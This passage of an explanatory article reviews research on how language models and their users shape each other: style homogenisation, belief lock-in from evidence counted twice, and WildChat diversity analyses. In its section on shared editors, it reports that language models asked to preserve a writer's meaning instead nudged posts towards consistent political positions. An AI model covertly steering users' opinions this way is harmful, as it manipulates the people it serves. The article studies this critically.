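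This is no longer true when the two groups conform unequally. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, a fixed model at 0.5 leaves them at 0.47 and 0.77, a gap of 0.3. Retraining moves the model towards the group that conforms less, the other group follows the model, and the gap falls to 0.108.

### Giving each writer a personal model

A developer can preserve more variety by personalising the model. Suppose a share ρ of the new material for each writer's model comes from that writer, and the rest comes from everyone. If all writers give their models the same weight c, the gap between two writers settles at (1 − c)/(1 − ρc) times the gap between their preferences. With c = 0.5 and ρ = 2/3, the groups settle at 0.275 and 0.725 instead of 0.35 and 0.65. With ρ = 1, they return to 0.2 and 0.8, because each model learns only from its own writer.

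Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers and ten features for 200 steps, with random preferences, adaptation rates and conformity. They measured variety by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of writers, which is zero when all styles are identical. This average started at about 0.175 and ended at 0.057 with a shared retrained model, 0.095 with partly personalised models (ρ = 2/3) and 0.171 with fully personalised ones. With a fixed shared model, it ended between 0.057 and 0.095.

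In all these simulations, variety reached its lowest point after about five steps and then partly recovered. A short experiment could therefore overstate the long-run loss. But the values were not estimated from real writers, so the simulations can't show how much variety chatbots are likely to remove.

Thejaswi and colleagues study how much writers would choose to conform to a fixed model. They assume that a writer gains from sounding standard, loses by giving up a preferred style, and gains from standing out. If these effects have strengths 3, 1 and 1 for everyone, each writer chooses to give the model a weight of 2/3, but a weight of 1/2 would make them better off as a group. The two weights differ because a writer who conforms makes it harder for others to stand out and has no reason to count that loss.

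The result assumes that writers' styles differ from the norm in unrelated ways. If two writers have similar styles, one can help the other stand out by conforming. If nobody values standing out, the weight writers choose is also best for the group, and uniformity is just useful standardisation.

### A shared editor with its own bias

In the writing model, retraining makes the norm an average of what people prefer. A real language model can also add its own bias. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. The edits nudged posts in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different families had largely similar biases, so people who use competing products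 may in effect share one model.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then place such an editor between people in a social network. Each person mixes their original opinion with their neighbours' posts, and the editor moves every post part of the way towards an opinion it treats as neutral. For example, suppose everyone's original opinion is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they give it a weight of 0.2 and their neighbours' posts a weight of 0.8. If the editor moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, the population settles where

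$$x=0.2\times0.4+0.8\,(0.9x+0.1\times0.8)$$

This gives x = 0.514. A single edit moves a post only from 0.4 to 0.44, but the final shift in opinion is nearly three times as large because people respond to one another's edited posts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that opinions converge to a single equilibrium when the edits have this linear form. The equilibrium depends on the editor's neutral point, so opinions can converge reliably and still be biased. This editor is never retrained. If the developer retrained it so that its neutral point matched people's current average, opinions in the example would return to 0.4. The bias would last only if something else, such as post-training, kept adding it back.

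### Counting the same evidence twice

The shift in that example isn't an error, because there is no true opinion. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers questions that have a right answer. People may treat a model as an independent source, even though it learned from them. Someone might tell a chatbot about an observation, hear it back from a later version and count it as a second observation. The model then learns from this overconfident person and passes the overconfidence on to others.

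Their formal model has N agents, one of which is a language model and the rest people. The people all want to estimate the same unknown number, and each makes a new, noisy measurement every round. The formal model represents confidence as precision, which is one divided by the variance of a belief. The precisions of independent measurements add up, so ten equally good measurements give a person ten times the precision of one.

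In each round, people combine their own measurements with the model's latest belief, and the model combines the latest beliefs of all the people. A trust matrix records how much each agent counts the precision claimed by the others. With one model and two people, its entries are:

| | Trust in the model | Trust in person 1 | Trust in person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
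| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

The model counts a fraction λ₁ of each person's claimed precision, and each person counts a fraction λ₂ of the model's. People don't hear from one another, so the matrix entries linking them are zero. Each additional person adds a row and a column of the same form.

Suppose the model currently claims precision x and each person claims y. Leaving new measurements aside, one round turns the model's precision into (N − 1)λ₁y and each person's into λ₂x. After another round, each person's precision is

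$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\,y$$

If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, each repetition of old evidence counts for less than the one before, so new measurements eventually dominate and beliefs converge to the truth. If it is above 1, each repetition counts for more. Claimed precision then grows exponentially, while the precision people gain from new measurements grows only in proportion to time. With 100 people and one model, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1 whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1.

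Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, beliefs approached the truth. At 1.0, they also tended towards it, but the agents became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong belief. The theorem as printed is about the average of each agent's own measurements, which always approaches the truth. The proof, however, is about the belief that also includes what other agents report, and the result makes sense only for that belief.

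### Growing confidence instead of growing error

This failure differs from runaway drift, in which the developer can see the prediction errors grow. In the lock-in model, every belief is a weighted average of measurements, so beliefs settle rather than grow without bound. People agree with the language model, and everyone becomes increasingly sure. In the running example, people's response to the language model approaches b = 1, and new evidence affects them less and less.

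Early measurements carry more weight because they have more time to be repeated. Above the threshold, each two-round delay in making a measurement divides its weight in the final belief by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this product is 1.1, measurements from the first 50 rounds end up with about 91% of the weight, however long people continue measuring.

For example, suppose the true value is 0, but a faulty instrument gives readings that average 1 until someone repairs it after 50 rounds. People who pooled 1,000 rounds of measurements correctly would estimate 0.05. The locked-in population would stay at about 0.91 and be almost certain of it. Contrary evidence keeps arriving, but people give it hardly any weight. This differs from the lock-in caused by users' choices, described earlier, in which the alternatives disappear from the data.

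Without a systematic mistake of this kind, the final belief can be very accurate. The theorem shows only that beliefs won't converge to exactly the true value, and Qiu and colleagues call any other limit false. At 1.1, with 100 people and a model that makes no measurements of its own, the typical final error is about 1.5% of the typical error of a single measurement. That is as accurate as correctly pooling 42 rounds of everyone's measurements. The population's answer might therefore be good enough for most purposes, even though its certainty is unjustified.

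Qiu and colleagues describe the threshold as a weak condition because the required trust falls as N grows. This assumes that the model adds up people's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the threshold would be λ₂ = 1 for any number of people. Lock-in would then require people to give the model's claimed precision a weight above 1. Ordinary language model training seems closer to averaging, because cross-entropy retraining copies how often people express a belief and how confidently they express it. If a million people each said they were 70% sure, the model would learn to express 70% confidence, not certainty. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less, which would further weaken the effect of N.

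### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. The 100 simulated people and the authority they consulted were all copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They included whether the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision was the worst thing to happen to American politics and whether population decline is good for future generations.

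In each round, the authority read the group's stated beliefs and gave its own view. The simulated people believed it was an expert and updated their opinions according to a level of trust the researchers had assigned. A larger model then placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions became less varied and the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the question of whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, opinions began in two clusters and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds.

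The result is hard to interpret because the instructions favoured it. They told participants not to call the issue complex and to take an unambiguous stance, which makes moderate positions hard to keep. They also told the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, so minority views could easily disappear. Every participant was the same language model, which may have had its own preferred answer. To see how much the feedback mattered, the researchers would need to compare these runs with runs where the authority ignored the group.

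Simulated people may also be poor substitutes for real ones. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares each human participant in an experiment with a language model simulating that person, after both have read messages from peers. All six models tested differ from people in three systematic ways. They show promise only when given the person's initial belief. Simulated beliefs also drift away from realistic starting points over several rounds, which makes a simulation of 200 rounds especially vulnerable.

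### What happened to WildChat users after updates

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations on a website offering OpenAI's models. It contains about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. For their main analysis, Qiu and colleagues removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked like automated use. They wanted to know whether users' messages became less varied, and whether the trend in variety turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

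They first used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad groups above them. Their main measure is based on the size of the smallest group that contains both concepts in a random pair. It ranges from 0 if the concepts are identical to 1 if they are completely unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if each pair's smallest shared group contained 1,000 concepts. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

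By this measure, variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The trend turned significantly downwards at all three version changes with usable data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. Alternative measures mostly gave the same result for two of these changes. But for the last GPT-3.5-turbo version, only two of the six measures fell significantly, and one rose slightly (p = 0.06).

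Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between people, the passage of time, language and other factors. The table shows the average change after each update, divided by the residual standard deviation from their statistical model.

| Measure of variety | Change per update | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure, moral, political and religious concepts | −0.12 | 0.07 |
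| Main measure, all concepts | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Main measure, all concepts, automated use removed | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Average depth of shared groups in the tree | −0.001 | 0.98 |
| Spread across topics | −0.14 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations | −0.14 | 0.030 |

All six changes are negative, but they are small and only two are significant. The six measures use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

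A drop in variety after an update could also have other causes. A new version can differ in its abilities, style and refusals, any of which could change what people ask. The analysis can't separate the effect of training on newer human data from that of everything else that changed. A developer estimating b from successive models faces the same difficulty. Access to GPT-4 on the site was also interrupted from July to November, and other events may have coincided with the updates. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

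The mix of users may also have changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies a larger version of WildChat, finds that individuals' habits were hard to change, while the population moved towards the behaviour of its most active users. A population can become less varied in this way even if no individual does. The paper also finds differences between WildChat users and users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and warns that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user.

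Even a reliable fall in variety wouldn't show that people had adopted false beliefs. A user who asks only about tax law has narrow interests but may be learning a great deal about it. The measure records which concepts people mention, not what they believe about them, so two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate can look very similar.

### Whether lock-in is inevitable

Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the feedback loop will "eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs". Their theorem supports this on the condition that people never learn that the model is repeating their own evidence and that trust stays above the threshold. An extension of the theorem allows trust to change, but only slowly and without falling below the threshold.

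If people's trust falls far enough, the excess confidence fades and lock-in in this model ends. Suppose (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1.1 for 200 rounds, which inflates the oldest evidence by a factor of about 14,000. If a scandal then reduces trust enough to lower the value to 0.9, undoing that inflation takes about 180 more rounds. People's own measurements keep accumulating in the meantime, so their beliefs return towards the truth.

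Qiu and colleagues also mention that fact-checking, or abilities that models acquire independently of people, might prevent lock-in, but they leave this question open. For example, a model can learn some mathematics and programming from automatic checks of its answers, without relying on what people believe.

How well such sources work depends on how the developer uses them. If the developer treats a fact-checker's findings as just another set of measurements, they are soon outweighed above the threshold, like everyone else's. The developer could instead give checked facts 10% of the weight in every retraining, however confident people have become. People who copy the model completely, starting from the mistaken estimate of 0.91, would then be within 0.01 of the truth after 43 retrainings. A constant share of reference data provides the same protection. This protection works only for questions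 that someone can check, so it would do little for moral and political opinions.

No one seems to have directly replicated or rebutted the lock-in study yet. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments, run either by companies on their own chatbots or by outside researchers who use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. To test for lock-in, such an experiment would have to give people new evidence against a belief that the model had reinforced and measure how far they changed their minds, which neither the simulation nor the WildChat analysis did.
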